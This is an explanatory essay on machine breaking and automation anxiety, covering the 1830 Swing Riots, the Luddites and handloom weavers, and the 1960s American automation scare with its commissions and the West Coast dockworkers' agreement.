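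The estimate divides the difference in riots by the difference in machines. By the study's figures, 1,000 parishes entirely on heavy soil would have about 34 fewer recorded machines and 218 fewer riots than 1,000 similar parishes with no heavy soil. If soil influenced riots only through machines, the difference of 34 machines must account for the difference of 218 riots, which is 6.4 riots per machine. Allowing for differences between regions raises this to 6.6.

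### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The estimate based on soil is more than sixteen times as large as the one from the ordinary regression. Caprettini and Voth think the smaller estimate is too low, partly because farmers avoided machines where they expected trouble and partly because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them.

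Missing eight parishes out of nine lowers the ordinary estimate, because many of the parishes that supposedly had no machine did have one, and raises the soil-based estimate, because each recorded machine stands in for several others that no newspaper mentioned. If the records caught one machine in nine everywhere, the difference between the two groups of 1,000 parishes was about 300 machines rather than 34. Each machine would then account for about 0.7 riots, which is much easier to believe than six or seven. This calculation is rough, since parishes where rioters attacked machines may not have been typical.

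The soil-based estimate still looks too high. At 6.4 riots each, the roughly 600 machines in the data would account for more than 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The true number per machine could be lower, since the margin of error runs from about 3 to 9.5 riots per recorded machine, or from 0.4 to 12 with the most cautious correction in Caprettini and Voth's draft for similarities between neighboring parishes. When they compared only parishes within the same county, the estimate fell to 4.4. The study is therefore good evidence that machines caused riots, though its estimate of how many is unreliable.

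This argument depends on soil affecting riots only through threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth checked for other links. Parishes with heavy soil were much like the others in population density, poor relief, the share of people working in agriculture and the share of land under cereals. They had not been noticeably calmer in earlier decades either, judging by 679 arsons and machine attacks that newspapers reported between 1758 and 1829. The difference appeared only in the Swing years. In their draft, Caprettini and Voth calculated that other effects of soil would have to explain about three-quarters of its link with riots before chance could account for the result.

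The most likely other influence is wheat farming itself. After a bad harvest, laborers on wheat farms may have had less to live on than laborers elsewhere, with or without a machine in the barn. The calm of earlier decades would not rule this out if it only mattered in a year as bad as 1830, and 679 incidents spread over seventy years and nearly 10,000 parishes are a weak test anyway. An earlier version of the study, described in an abstract by Caprettini, used a different instrument, a United Nations measure of the soil's suitability for wheat. It also predicted unrest, but it has the same weakness. But a direct effect of wheat farming would have to be large to overturn the result, and nobody has shown that there was one.

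### Nearby towns and lost commons

Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between threshing machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing centers. They measured each parish's distance from the nearest of 15 centers, including Manchester, Leeds, Birmingham, London and Norwich. Each machine was associated with 0.54 more riots in the farther half of parishes and 0.17 more in the nearer half. They explain the difference with Hirschman's idea of exit, which is that people can leave a bad situation instead of protesting.

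The LSE article's stronger claim, that areas near the growing towns saw little violence, does not fit the study's own figures. The average number of riots was 0.31 in both the nearer and farther halves of the sample. Being near a town weakened the link between threshing machines and riots, but it did not reduce the number of riots overall. One reason may be that London and Norwich count as manufacturing centers, and both were close to areas with a lot of rioting.

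Enclosure seems to have strengthened the link between threshing machines and riots. It turned common land, where laborers had often kept a cow or a few sheep, into private fields, which left them more dependent on wages. In the Caprettini and Voth draft, each machine was associated with 0.62 more riots in districts with a lot of enclosure by 1800 and 0.22 more in districts with less. The published article measures enclosure up to 1820 and reports the same pattern.

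These results are weaker than the main one. The soil method does not work well with only half the parishes, so Caprettini and Voth returned to the ordinary regression and describe the results as suggestive. A village near Manchester differed from one in Sussex in many ways besides access to factory jobs, probably including what farmers had to pay. The enclosure figures are also partly guesswork, because the source gives how much land each district had enclosed by 1870, and they estimated the earlier figure from the pace of enclosure in the whole county.

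### Why 1830?

Threshing machines had been spreading for thirty years when the riots began, so something else must explain the timing. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He said that "someone's always going to throw a match" and that the real question is why the forest was dry.

The failed harvest of 1829, the unusually wet spring and summer of 1830, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium may all have helped to set off the riots. But people all over England heard about the revolutions, so the news does not explain why laborers rioted in Wiltshire, Kent and Norfolk and mostly stayed quiet in Wales. Weather varied more from place to place, but when Caprettini and Voth took account of it and of enclosure, the link between machines and riots hardly changed.

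The Poor Law's role is harder to assess. Rioters assaulted the officials who ran it, and one of their demands was to separate poor relief from wages. Mokyr and colleagues suggest that Irish immigration also put pressure on incomes. Caprettini and Voth did not have enough data to include either in their regressions. Their soil test partly makes up for this, at least for the Poor Law, because relief spending was about the same on heavy and light soils in the 1,251 parishes with records.

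They do offer some evidence, though it is thin, for the plausible idea that former soldiers played a part. Parishes with fewer men relative to women in 1801 had more riots in 1830, and they take the shortage of men as a sign that more had gone to fight in the wars with France. But men also left villages to find work, and a soldier who was 20 in 1801 would have been almost 50 when the riots started.

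*The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021) compared parishes on twelve other characteristics. Parishes in cereal-growing regions had 0.11 more riots than similar parishes elsewhere, about half the average in the data. Wealthier parishes also had more riots, possibly because of inequality or because laborers expected bigger concessions there. Threshing machines were not among the twelve, so the result for cereals could reflect the machines, the long winters without work that came with growing grain, or both. The paper found no overall link between enclosure and riots, although riots spread more easily into parishes with enclosed land. This fits the idea that enclosure made other grievances worse without causing riots by itself.

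### How one riot led to another

Neighboring parishes often had the same soil, weather and poverty, so they could riot in the same month without influencing each other. Aidt and colleagues dealt with this by following 10,335 English parishes for 40 weeks and comparing each parish with itself in different weeks. In the autumn of 1830, the number of riots nearby changed from week to week, while a parish's soil and poverty hardly changed.

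They found that each riot within 10 kilometers, about as far as laborers usually traveled, added 0.0029 riots in a parish the following week. That is more than half the average of 0.0054 riots per parish per week. The average parish had 34 others within that distance, so a riot there led to about 0.1 more riots among them the following week. This average includes many quiet weeks. In the middle of the wave, a riot in a previously calm area led to about 1.7 more nearby within a week, which is enough for unrest to keep growing. The effect dropped suddenly after December.

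News seems to have traveled mostly by word of mouth. Parishes near a fair had more riots the week after it, especially if there had already been riots near the fair. Reports that the authorities had made concessions apparently circulated at a fair in Norwich on November 27, and two days later rioting broke out in several parishes around the city. Aidt and colleagues found no clear effect from being near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper. Most farm laborers could not read, so the newspaper result is not very surprising.

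Arrests in a parish reduced rioting there the following week but had no clear effect on neighboring parishes. Laborers may not have heard about arrests elsewhere, or they may have heard but thought they were safe in their own village. Fires and threatening letters spread about twice as easily as machine breaking and other large actions. One person could burn a hayrick, but breaking a threshing machine required a crowd and a machine nearby.

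Local organizers probably helped the riots spread. Riots spread almost three times as strongly into parishes that had recently petitioned Parliament about slavery, Catholic rights or parliamentary reform, and Aidt and colleagues treat these petitions as a sign that a parish had activists. Petitioning parishes also had more people, craftsmen and professionals, so the difference may partly reflect their size. But roughly 16% of the arrested rioters whose jobs we know were village craftsmen or traders, many of whom could read. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that riots were more likely to spread from neighboring parishes into those with more craftsmen, traders and petitions, but that these parishes were no more likely to riot when the area around them was quiet. This suggests that organizers mainly helped laborers who were already angry join riots that had begun nearby.

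The number of riots due to contagion is much less clear. Aidt and Leon-Ablan estimate that when local conditions caused one additional riot, about three more followed elsewhere. An earlier working paper, Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2017), implies fewer than two. The week-by-week study's long-run average is only 0.13. The highest figure comes from comparing total riots across parishes, which makes it harder to distinguish contagion from conditions that neighbors shared. The lowest is an average over all 40 weeks, so it understates contagion in November.

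Contagion also makes the effect of machines harder to measure. Riots that began over a thresher could spread to villages that had none, so a comparison of parishes with and without machines could understate the machines' effect. The soil-based estimate may instead overstate the effect of each machine, because parishes on light soil tend to be next to each other and riots could spread between them.

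## Did machine breaking stop the machines or win reforms?

Power looms, shearing frames and threshing machines all replaced hand work in the end, but machine breaking could still have delayed them, won better pay or poor relief, or frightened the people in power into political reform. It could also have made things worse for the machine breakers by provoking repression. The evidence on these four results is uneven, and the answer is different for each.

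### Looms and shearing frames

Hobsbawm thought that the rapid defeat of the Luddites had misled people into believing that machine breaking never worked. But there is little sign that it delayed the power loom. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite estimates of 2,400 power looms in Britain in 1813, the year after the Lancashire attacks, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. There might have been more without the attacks, but the slow start was probably due more to the loom itself, which was hardly faster than a handloom in the first decade of the nineteenth century. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast.

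The number of power looms grew fastest in 1824 and 1825, and workers rioted against them in 1826. This fits a pattern Hobsbawm described, in which employers tend to bring in machines in good years, when jobs are plentiful and few people object. By the time hard times return, the owners have already hired people to run the machines, and the hand workers can smash some of them but can no longer keep them out. Some employers also opposed the new looms. Merchants and woolen manufacturers in Rossendale, a Lancashire valley, passed resolutions against them some years before workers broke any.

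The croppers' early success against the small workshops around Leeds may have won them some years of work, though nobody can say how many. Hand cropping eventually died out anyway.

### Threshing machines after 1830

The best evidence that machine breaking delayed the machines comes from threshing. Hobsbawm called the laborers' campaign of 1830 the most effective of all, in a passage that Caprettini and Voth quote, and wrote that the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He thought the laborers had probably destroyed most of the threshing machines in the areas where they rioted.

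The machine breakers had help from the owners. A magistrates' clerk at Hindon in Wiltshire reported that farmers whose threshing machines were still intact were putting them out in the open for the crowds to destroy. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshers altogether. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, had to tell the magistrates in a sharp circular that machines were "as much entitled to the protection of the Law" as any other property.

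Fear of arson explains some of this, but many farmers also had little to lose by giving up their threshers. Labor was cheap in winter, and farmers paid local taxes to support unemployed laborers, so a thresher saved them less than it seemed to. Hobsbawm noted that new machines seldom paid off immediately. Owners are much easier to frighten out of using a machine that barely pays than one that is making them rich, which may be why the farm laborers did better than the weavers, despite having no unions and little money.

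### The claim that innovation slowed for decades

Caprettini and Voth once went further, claiming in a working paper revision dated September 30, 2019 that the riots slowed both the adoption of machines and the rate of patenting "for decades thereafter". People may cite this as a 2017 finding because the paper first appeared online in January 2017 and its catalog entry still has that date, but the abstract from that month doesn't mention a slowdown.

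To test whether the riots slowed invention, the researchers measured how far each parish was from the nearest machine that rioters had broken, and counted the inventors living there who registered patents in roughly the ten years after the riots. They left out parishes near the manufacturing centers. A parish at the average distance of 32 kilometers had a third more inventors than one where rioters had broken machines. To measure adoption, they searched newspapers from eight years between 1832 and 1853 for advertisements mentioning threshing or mowing machines. Among parishes within 35 kilometers of an attack on a thresher, those at the average distance adopted 42% more machines than those where the attacks took place. The researchers adjusted both comparisons for earlier patents or machines and for other differences between parishes.

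Caprettini and Voth had dropped the claim by their draft of December 9, 2019, where a sentence on enclosure replaces it in the abstract. It is also absent from the abstract and conclusions of the article they published in 2020. They give no reason in either version. They may have cut it to fit a short article, or a referee may have objected, but these are guesses.

The patent data end in 1843, so they cannot show that invention slowed for decades. The patent analysis also had no equivalent of the soil test, so places where rioters broke machines could have had fewer inventors later for some other reason, such as cheaper labor or a declining local economy. The advertisements may understate how many farmers used threshers, because a farmer who feared arson might keep a thresher but stop mentioning it in the newspaper. The adoption result agrees with Hobsbawm and is plausible for the areas with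 the most attacks. The patent result is much weaker and does not establish that riots can hold back invention for a generation.

### Better pay

Workers had won concessions by destroying property long before the Luddites. In one of Hobsbawm's examples, Northumberland miners burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable raise. In 1765 miners smashed machines and set coal on fire, and won the right to choose a new employer when their yearly contracts ended. The Luddites also won some concessions on wages.

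According to Caprettini and Voth, many farmers agreed to pay a minimum wage in 1830. But a farmer who agreed with 200 people in the yard had less reason to keep paying it once they had gone home and soldiers had arrived. The agreements show the laborers' power in November 1830, but they are poor evidence that the raises lasted.

### Did the riots help pass the Reform Act?

The Swing Riots may have most affected people who took no part in them. In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament. The Whigs, who took office that November, wanted to give these cities seats and let more property owners vote. In March 1831 their bill passed a crucial stage in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, needed a larger majority, so he asked the king for an election, which became in effect a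 referendum on reform.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used this election to test whether riots had made voters more favorable to reform. Most of the riots had taken place after the previous election, which was held in the summer of 1830. They counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared that number with the share of the constituency's seats won by the Whigs and their few Radical allies. They allowed for earlier election results, how the local members had voted on reform before the riots, who could vote, how far a patron controlled the seat, and the local economy.

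Each riot near a constituency was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of seats. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so the riots would account for about 4.5 points of the reformers' 13.7-point gain (from 42.9% to 56.6%). Aidt and Franck write that this estimate explains about half of the gain, but their figures imply closer to a third.

Two other methods gave larger effects. Constituencies with more than one riot nearby elected about 14 points more reformers than similar constituencies with one or none, which would explain roughly three-quarters of the total gain. Aidt and Franck also used walking time by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots, as an instrumental variable, as Caprettini and Voth did with soil. The estimate was 2.5 points per riot, or about 24 points in the average constituency. That is far more than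 the reformers gained, so it would mean that they would have lost heavily without the riots, which is hard to believe. Walking time also became a poor predictor of riots when Aidt and Franck controlled for each constituency's latitude and longitude, although a test designed for that problem still found an effect.

Aidt and Franck's other checks make it more likely that the riots had some effect, whatever its size. The number of riots near a constituency in 1830–31 did not predict how it had voted in 1826 or 1830, or how it would vote in 1835. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away made no clear difference either, so voters seem to have reacted to riots nearby. Aidt and Franck think these voters acted out of fear that the rioters would join forces with radicals in the cities, rather than out of sympathy for the laborers, and hoped that a limited reform would keep the middle class from leading a revolution.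 Grey had said the aim of reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

Members of Parliament seem to have cared less about unrest in the countryside. Aidt and Franck's later study of the Reform Bill's one-vote majority in March 1831, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that rural unrest near a member's constituency did not affect how he voted. Urban unrest had some influence, and petitions and peaceful public meetings had more. Some members also voted for the bill because they or their counties stood to gain from it.

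The bill could also have failed at several points besides the election. The House of Lords rejected it later in 1831, and it became law in June 1832 only after unrest broke out in the industrial towns and the king promised to create new lords if necessary. The Whig leaders had wanted reform before the riots began. Aidt and Franck conclude that Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself without the riots, but not in 1832. The riots probably helped the Whigs win a working majority, but a study of one election cannot prove that reform would not have passed in 1832 without them.

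The Reform Act did not give the rioters themselves the vote, which is a very good reason not to call it a victory for machine breakers. It gave the vote to householders in the towns with property worth at least £10 a year and to tenants in the counties who paid at least £50 in rent, raising the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Most farm laborers had to wait until 1884. Their exclusion is consistent with Aidt and Franck's explanation, in which the Whigs wanted to win over the middle class so that they could safely leave the laborers out.

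Two years later, the new Parliament made the laborers' position worse. A royal commission on the Poor Law had examined 410 cases to find the causes of the riots, and attributed 300 to low wages and unemployment and the rest to agitators or beer shops. Yet the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 made relief harder to get. It aimed to stop parishes from supporting able-bodied people outside workhouses, which were deliberately unpleasant. This was a serious threat to a laborer with no threshing to do in January, though some parishes applied the new rules less strictly than others.

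Both parties already agreed before the riots that the old Poor Law needed changing. The riots made the subject more urgent, but they were not the only cause of the new law. The people who depended on relief had no vote on the changes.

### Hanging and transportation

The courts sentenced 252 rioters to death. The government executed only a small share of them and commuted most of the other sentences, usually to transportation to the Australian penal colonies. The courts sentenced many other rioters to transportation. Transportation often meant exile for life, because even people who had served their sentence could seldom afford the voyage home.

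The crackdown did the government little political harm because the Tories tacitly supported it. Aidt and Franck checked whether voters had rewarded the Whigs for restoring order and found contradictory results. The Whigs did better in counties where courts gave harsher sentences, but worse in counties where the government had set up a special commission to try rioters quickly.

The most certain result for the people who took part was punishment. The laborers may have kept threshing machines out of some barns for years, but some were imprisoned or exiled, and some were executed.

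### Engels' pause

Defenders of machinery told workers that it would eventually make everyone richer. It did, but this took decades. From about 1800 to 1840, output per worker in Britain rose while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

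Economists disagree about when the pause ended and how complete it was. Acemoglu and Johnson think real wages across the economy were largely flat from the end of the 1700s until well into the 1820s and probably began to rise in the 1830s, with prosperity more widely shared after about 1850. But the estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 in their own summary of the evidence differ widely. Growth was 8% using farm wages and Allen's price index, 21% using Charles Feinstein's wage series, and 40% using Gregory Clark's.

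Acemoglu and Johnson consider the debate over price indexes largely settled in Allen's favor, but the disagreement over wages remains. Even Clark's figure works out to only about half a percent a year, so a worker who started work in 1770 could easily have died before noticing much improvement.

### The handloom weavers

Average wages don't show that spinning machines made handloom weavers prosperous before another machine ruined them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took about 2,000 hours of labor in 1780 and 300 by around 1795. The flood of cheap yarn created more work for weavers, who reportedly earned as much as 40 shillings for a four-day week. Former spinners took up weaving, and after riots in 1779 cotton workers stopped trying to keep out spinning machines. Displacement brought little lasting resistance here because spinners could move to a better job, often in the same village.

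Then the weavers' own average pay fell from 20 shillings a week in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Weavers who wanted the government's help had a reason to exaggerate their poverty, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

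Handloom weavers' wages had already been falling for years by 1813, when there was only about one power loom for every 90 handloom weavers. The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame, therefore does not explain the early decline very well. A better explanation is that weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up, while the war had damaged their export markets. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. Power looms probably did much more harm after 1820, when they were faster and far more common.

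Surprisingly few weavers left the trade, and there were still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s. There were not enough other jobs for them all. In 1820 the cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and no other industry nearby was booming. The historian David Landes thought the weavers were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline, even for better pay, which was probably true of some of them.

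### Why did the gains take so long?

The weavers' troubles may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that he had been wrong. The Stone Center (2026), a research center at MIT, says in a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's work that he changed his mind after seeing the weavers' collapse firsthand. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on the Poor Law and must have heard about low wages, but Acemoglu and Johnson themselves acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Mokyr and colleagues think he still expected machines to raise the demand for labor in the long run.

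Ricardo's revised view rests on the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten handloom weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, or 10 yards each. If two people with power looms can make 150 yards, output per worker rises to 75 yards, but the owner has no obvious reason to hire the other eight. Those eight gain only if cheaper cloth sells so well that the owner needs more people, if another industry expands, or if the technology creates new kinds of work. Spinning machines had created weaving jobs almost at once, but power looms had no such effect. Acemoglu and Johnson think new kinds of work became important only with the railways in the 1830s and became widespread after 1850.

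Acemoglu and Johnson take the other half of their explanation from Thompson, who paid more attention to power than Ricardo did. Factory owners decided who could use the machines, for how long and under what conditions, while most workers had no vote and for many years no legal right to form a union. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that even a technology that makes workers more valuable may not raise their pay if they cannot bargain for a share of the gains.

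This is plausible, but new industries, unions and voting rights all grew over the same decades, so we cannot tell from British history alone how much each contributed. The weavers' experience is a reason to doubt that bargaining rights alone would have been enough. Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824, but weavers' pay kept falling into the 1830s. More than 200,000 people were competing to do work that a machine could do faster, so a union would have had very little bargaining power.

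## Why did the 1960s automation scare lead to commissions and contracts but no revolt?

American workers who feared new machines around 1960 had more to fall back on than the handloom weavers. They could strike legally, and many had contracts that made employers lay off the newest workers first. Most could draw unemployment insurance, although it replaced only about 35% of their previous earnings on average, according to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Even so, for several years politicians, union leaders and journalists thought automation might put millions of people out of work for good.

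### How the alarm grew

Fear of automation began before the recession that made it famous. James Robinson later recalled in the *Detroit Free Press* that in 1957 and 1958 some forecasters expected unemployment to reach 10% in 1965 as computerized machines took over the assembly lines. A recession began in April 1960. Unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. When *TIME* ran its story on the "automation jobless" in February 1961, 5.4 million people were out of work. Its reporters admitted that nobody had worked out how many of them had lost their jobs to machines and how many to the recession.

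While running for president, John F. Kennedy warned union members that automation was "already threatening to destroy thousands of jobs and wipe out entire plants" (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*, 1960). His *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation*, in January 1962, called the problem "as important as any we face". At *The President's News Conference* of February 14, 1962, a reporter cited a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year. Kennedy answered that maintaining full employment while automation replaced men was "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties".

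He also said that the country needed 25,000 new jobs a week, both for displaced workers and for people entering the labor market. That comes to 1.3 million a year, fewer than the 1.8 million displaced workers alone. Both numbers can be right only if many displaced workers moved into existing jobs, such as those left by retirees. In that case, the 1.8 million figure is a poor measure of how many people machines put out of work for long.

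Magazines made the threat easy to picture. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) describes a 1963 photograph in *Life* of the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool controlled by punched paper tape, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. An official at one plant with the machine said that 60% of the union's members there would lose their jobs unless the work week got shorter. But there were only 180 of these machines in the country, which would have replaced about 3,200 workers if each had replaced 18.

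### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that was the most radical document of the scare. The committee's members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the student activist Tom Hayden and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for combining computers with machines that regulate themselves. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation.

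Most people get their income from a job, so the committee argued that if machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor, displaced workers would have little money to buy those goods. Factories would then make less than they could and employ even fewer people. The economy could therefore have idle factories and poor families at the same time. Creating more jobs would not fix this for long, because machines would soon do the new work too. The committee concluded that the government should guarantee every family "an adequate income as a matter of right", whether or not anyone in it worked.

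The committee cited as evidence that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%, and the committee thought over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out many who had stopped looking. Of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, it attributed only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts.

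The point about people who had stopped looking for work was sound, but the rest of the evidence was weaker. Output per hour usually rises quickly when an economy is recovering from a recession, as it was in 1961, so three years of fast gains did not show that a new era had begun. The years from 1957 to 1962 also included two recessions, which reduce private hiring with or without computers.

Even these radicals rejected slowing technological change so that the economy could adapt, and they wanted public planners to encourage cybernation. Their long list of measures for the transition included one possible constraint, which was to use the government's licensing power "to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation to minimize hardship". Most of the list consisted of public works, housing, teacher training and higher taxes on excess profits. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald objected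 in a footnote that machines would also fill the new conventional jobs.

A White House lawyer replied two weeks later, promising "thoughtful consideration" and saying that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. A presidential commission on national goals had recommended one in 1960, before the memorandum was written (Godin 2015, *Technological Change*).

### Too few skills or too little spending?

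Economists agreed that unemployment was too high but disagreed about the cause. Some thought it was structural, meaning that the jobless lacked the skills employers wanted. Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, told a Senate subcommittee in 1963 that automation and other changes had twisted the demand for labor toward educated workers and away from everyone else. He predicted that if the government tried to cure unemployment by increasing spending, employers would run short of skilled workers long before they hired the unskilled.

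Walter Heller, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, thought the main problem was that people and businesses were not buying enough to keep everyone employed. He thought a large tax cut would help by leaving them with more money to spend. He also supported training, but did not think it could do much if there were too few jobs for the people who finished it.

The dispute produced some odd allies. The sociologist Daniel Bell pointed out in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 that conservatives and Federal Reserve officials liked the structural explanation because it gave them a reason to oppose deficit spending. Members of the Triple Revolution committee liked it because it suggested that ordinary economic policy could not work.

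The National Commission set out the arithmetic behind the demand explanation. To keep unemployment steady, output has to grow by roughly the growth in productivity plus the growth in the labor force, minus any fall in working hours. For the late 1960s the commission expected productivity to rise by 2.8% a year, the labor force to rise by 1.9%, and hours to fall by perhaps 0.3%, so output would have to grow by about 4.4% a year. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4% a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment.

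This alone does not prove that machines didn't contribute to unemployment, because the economy can fall short of the required growth rate either when faster productivity growth raises that rate or when spending is weak. The commission blamed demand partly because the government could do something about it. Killingsworth and Heller disagreed mainly about whether extra spending would reach workers with little education.

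The commission thought it would, and compared the labor market to a line of people waiting for work. Employers hire from the front, starting with the workers they prefer. Schooling helps determine a worker's place in line, but the total demand for labor determines how far back employers go. On this view, a high school dropout who was perfectly able to work could be unemployed because there were too few jobs.

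The 1964 tax cut let economists test Killingsworth's argument, which implied that the least educated would be left behind. They gained the most. During 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had stopped at high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. Bell also cited the economist Robert Solow's finding that regional differences in unemployment had not grown between 1950 and 1960. They should have grown if automation was ruining particular places.

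Killingsworth held to his view and argued, much as the Triple Revolution committee had, that the unemployment rate missed poorly educated men who had left the labor force. The Vietnam War also makes the test less conclusive, because military spending and the draft were both rising by late 1965. But unemployment had already dropped to 5.0% by August 1964, before the main escalation, so the war was probably not the only cause of the decline.

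### How much automation was there?

Bell's main reply to the Triple Revolution committee was that there was little automation to see. A Labor Department study of 36 large industries had found that 16 were unlikely to use computers in the next decade and six would use them only in their offices. The other 14 might use them to control production, but eight of those, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized. The federal government was one of the heaviest users of computers. In ten agencies with about 1.3 million employees, computers had displaced 1,628 people over three years, and at most 2% of those, about 33 people, had lost their jobs.

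Those agencies were growing, as Bell acknowledged, so they could easily find people other work. The numbers show that a growing employer can automate without many layoffs, but that would not have reassured a printer or a coal miner.

The productivity figures did not show a revolution either. In the private economy, output per hour rose by 2% a year between 1909 and 1947, and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the increase came from farms, where output per worker was rising by 5.7% a year. The National Commission found that without agriculture, growth had risen from 2% to 2.5% a year. That was enough to double output per hour in 28 years rather than 36, but it was far from what the committee had described. Productivity growth slowed after about 1973.

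Bell and Solow were both members of the commission, so their views and its conclusions should not count as separate evidence. But the later slowdown in productivity is independent evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the committee's prediction.

Killingsworth's worry about less-educated workers looks more justified over a longer period. Akst cites estimates that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for those who had not finished high school. Trade, early retirement and the deep recession of 2009 all contributed, so these figures don't measure the effect of machines. But they suggest that low unemployment in the late 1960s had not solved the problem permanently.

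### Retraining, a tax cut and a commission

Kennedy proposed retraining in May 1961, and the Manpower Development and Training Act followed in March 1962. The federal government paid for courses and gave many unemployed trainees a weekly allowance for up to a year. Kennedy had wanted to train "several hundred thousand workers" over four years. If that meant 400,000, the program would have trained 100,000 a year, about one for every 18 people whom machines were supposedly replacing.

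According to the National Commission, the economic returns from this training covered its cost. But studies at the time did not assign people to courses at random, and workers who signed up may have been more likely to find a job anyway. As unemployment fell, officials shifted the program toward young and poor people who had never held a steady job, so it became less of a remedy for automation.

The tax cut of February 1964 was much bigger. It reduced income taxes by roughly $11 billion a year and brought the top personal rate down from 91% to 70%. Kennedy had proposed it to get the economy growing, and most of the people who benefited had no connection with automation, but it probably did more than retraining to end the scare. By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment was down to about 4%.

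The commission had 14 members, including Walter Reuther of the auto workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. Watson took no part in any recommendation involving computers, because IBM sold them. The members concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Machines had partly determined which people lost their jobs, but the growth of total spending determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. The members called slowing productivity growth to save jobs "utterly self-defeating" because it would hold down wages and living standards.

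Reuther and two other union leaders on the commission thought the report lacked urgency, and they wanted national economic planning. Two businessmen, Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, thought it gave technology too little credit. Johnson had asked the commission to consider working hours, but its members could not agree on anything useful. This was a serious failure because shorter hours were what many unions wanted most.

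But none of the 14 members asked for slower automation, and the business members supported help for displaced workers partly because they saw it as a way to avoid constraints on automation. Sporn and Haggerty wrote that with vigorous relief programs "resistance to change can be reduced and further technological progress promoted".

Congress eventually acted on some of the commission's proposals, usually years later and for other reasons as well.

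| What the commission proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| A five-year program of public jobs for people who could not find other work, starting with about 500,000 | Congress funded public jobs from 1971. They employed more than 700,000 people at their peak in 1978, but funding ended in the early 1980s |
| Serious study of a minimum income for families, perhaps through a negative income tax, under which the poorest receive money instead of paying it | President Nixon's version passed the House in 1970 and died in the Senate. Congress created a smaller tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975 |
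| Study of federal insurance for private pensions | Congress set it up in 1974 |
| As much notice as possible before a large plant closes | Congress required 60 days' notice from larger employers in 1988 |
| Fourteen years of free public education | No national law |
| A fully federal employment service | The states continued to run it |

Of the commission's proposals, the income floor was the closest to what the Triple Revolution committee had wanted. The committee thought jobs were disappearing, but the commission expected most people to keep earning a living and wanted the floor for those who could not, such as the disabled and families with nobody able to work. The commission reported that the various plans would cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on how generous they were.

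### The dockworkers' bargain

Some workers did resist new machines, usually through unions in trades where a whole occupation was at risk. The best-known bargain was on the West Coast docks. Longshoremen unloaded ships largely by hand, and their union had won rules that capped the cargo in each sling, set a minimum gang size and, in some cases, required the men to handle the same cargo twice. These rules created work but made machinery much less useful to employers.

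In the late 1950s Harry Bridges, the union's president, and other leaders decided that they could not keep the rules forever and should sell them instead. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, the employers could bring in machines and drop unnecessary men from the gangs. In return, they promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman because of the changes. They also agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund, for a total of about $29 million by mid-1966.

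The money mainly helped older men retire, with benefits of up to $7,920 for those with long service, and backed a guarantee of weekly pay for the remaining men if machines left them with too few hours. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a recession or a strike. Employers therefore reduced the number of longshoremen over time without dismissing any registered men, and the men got a share of what the machines saved.

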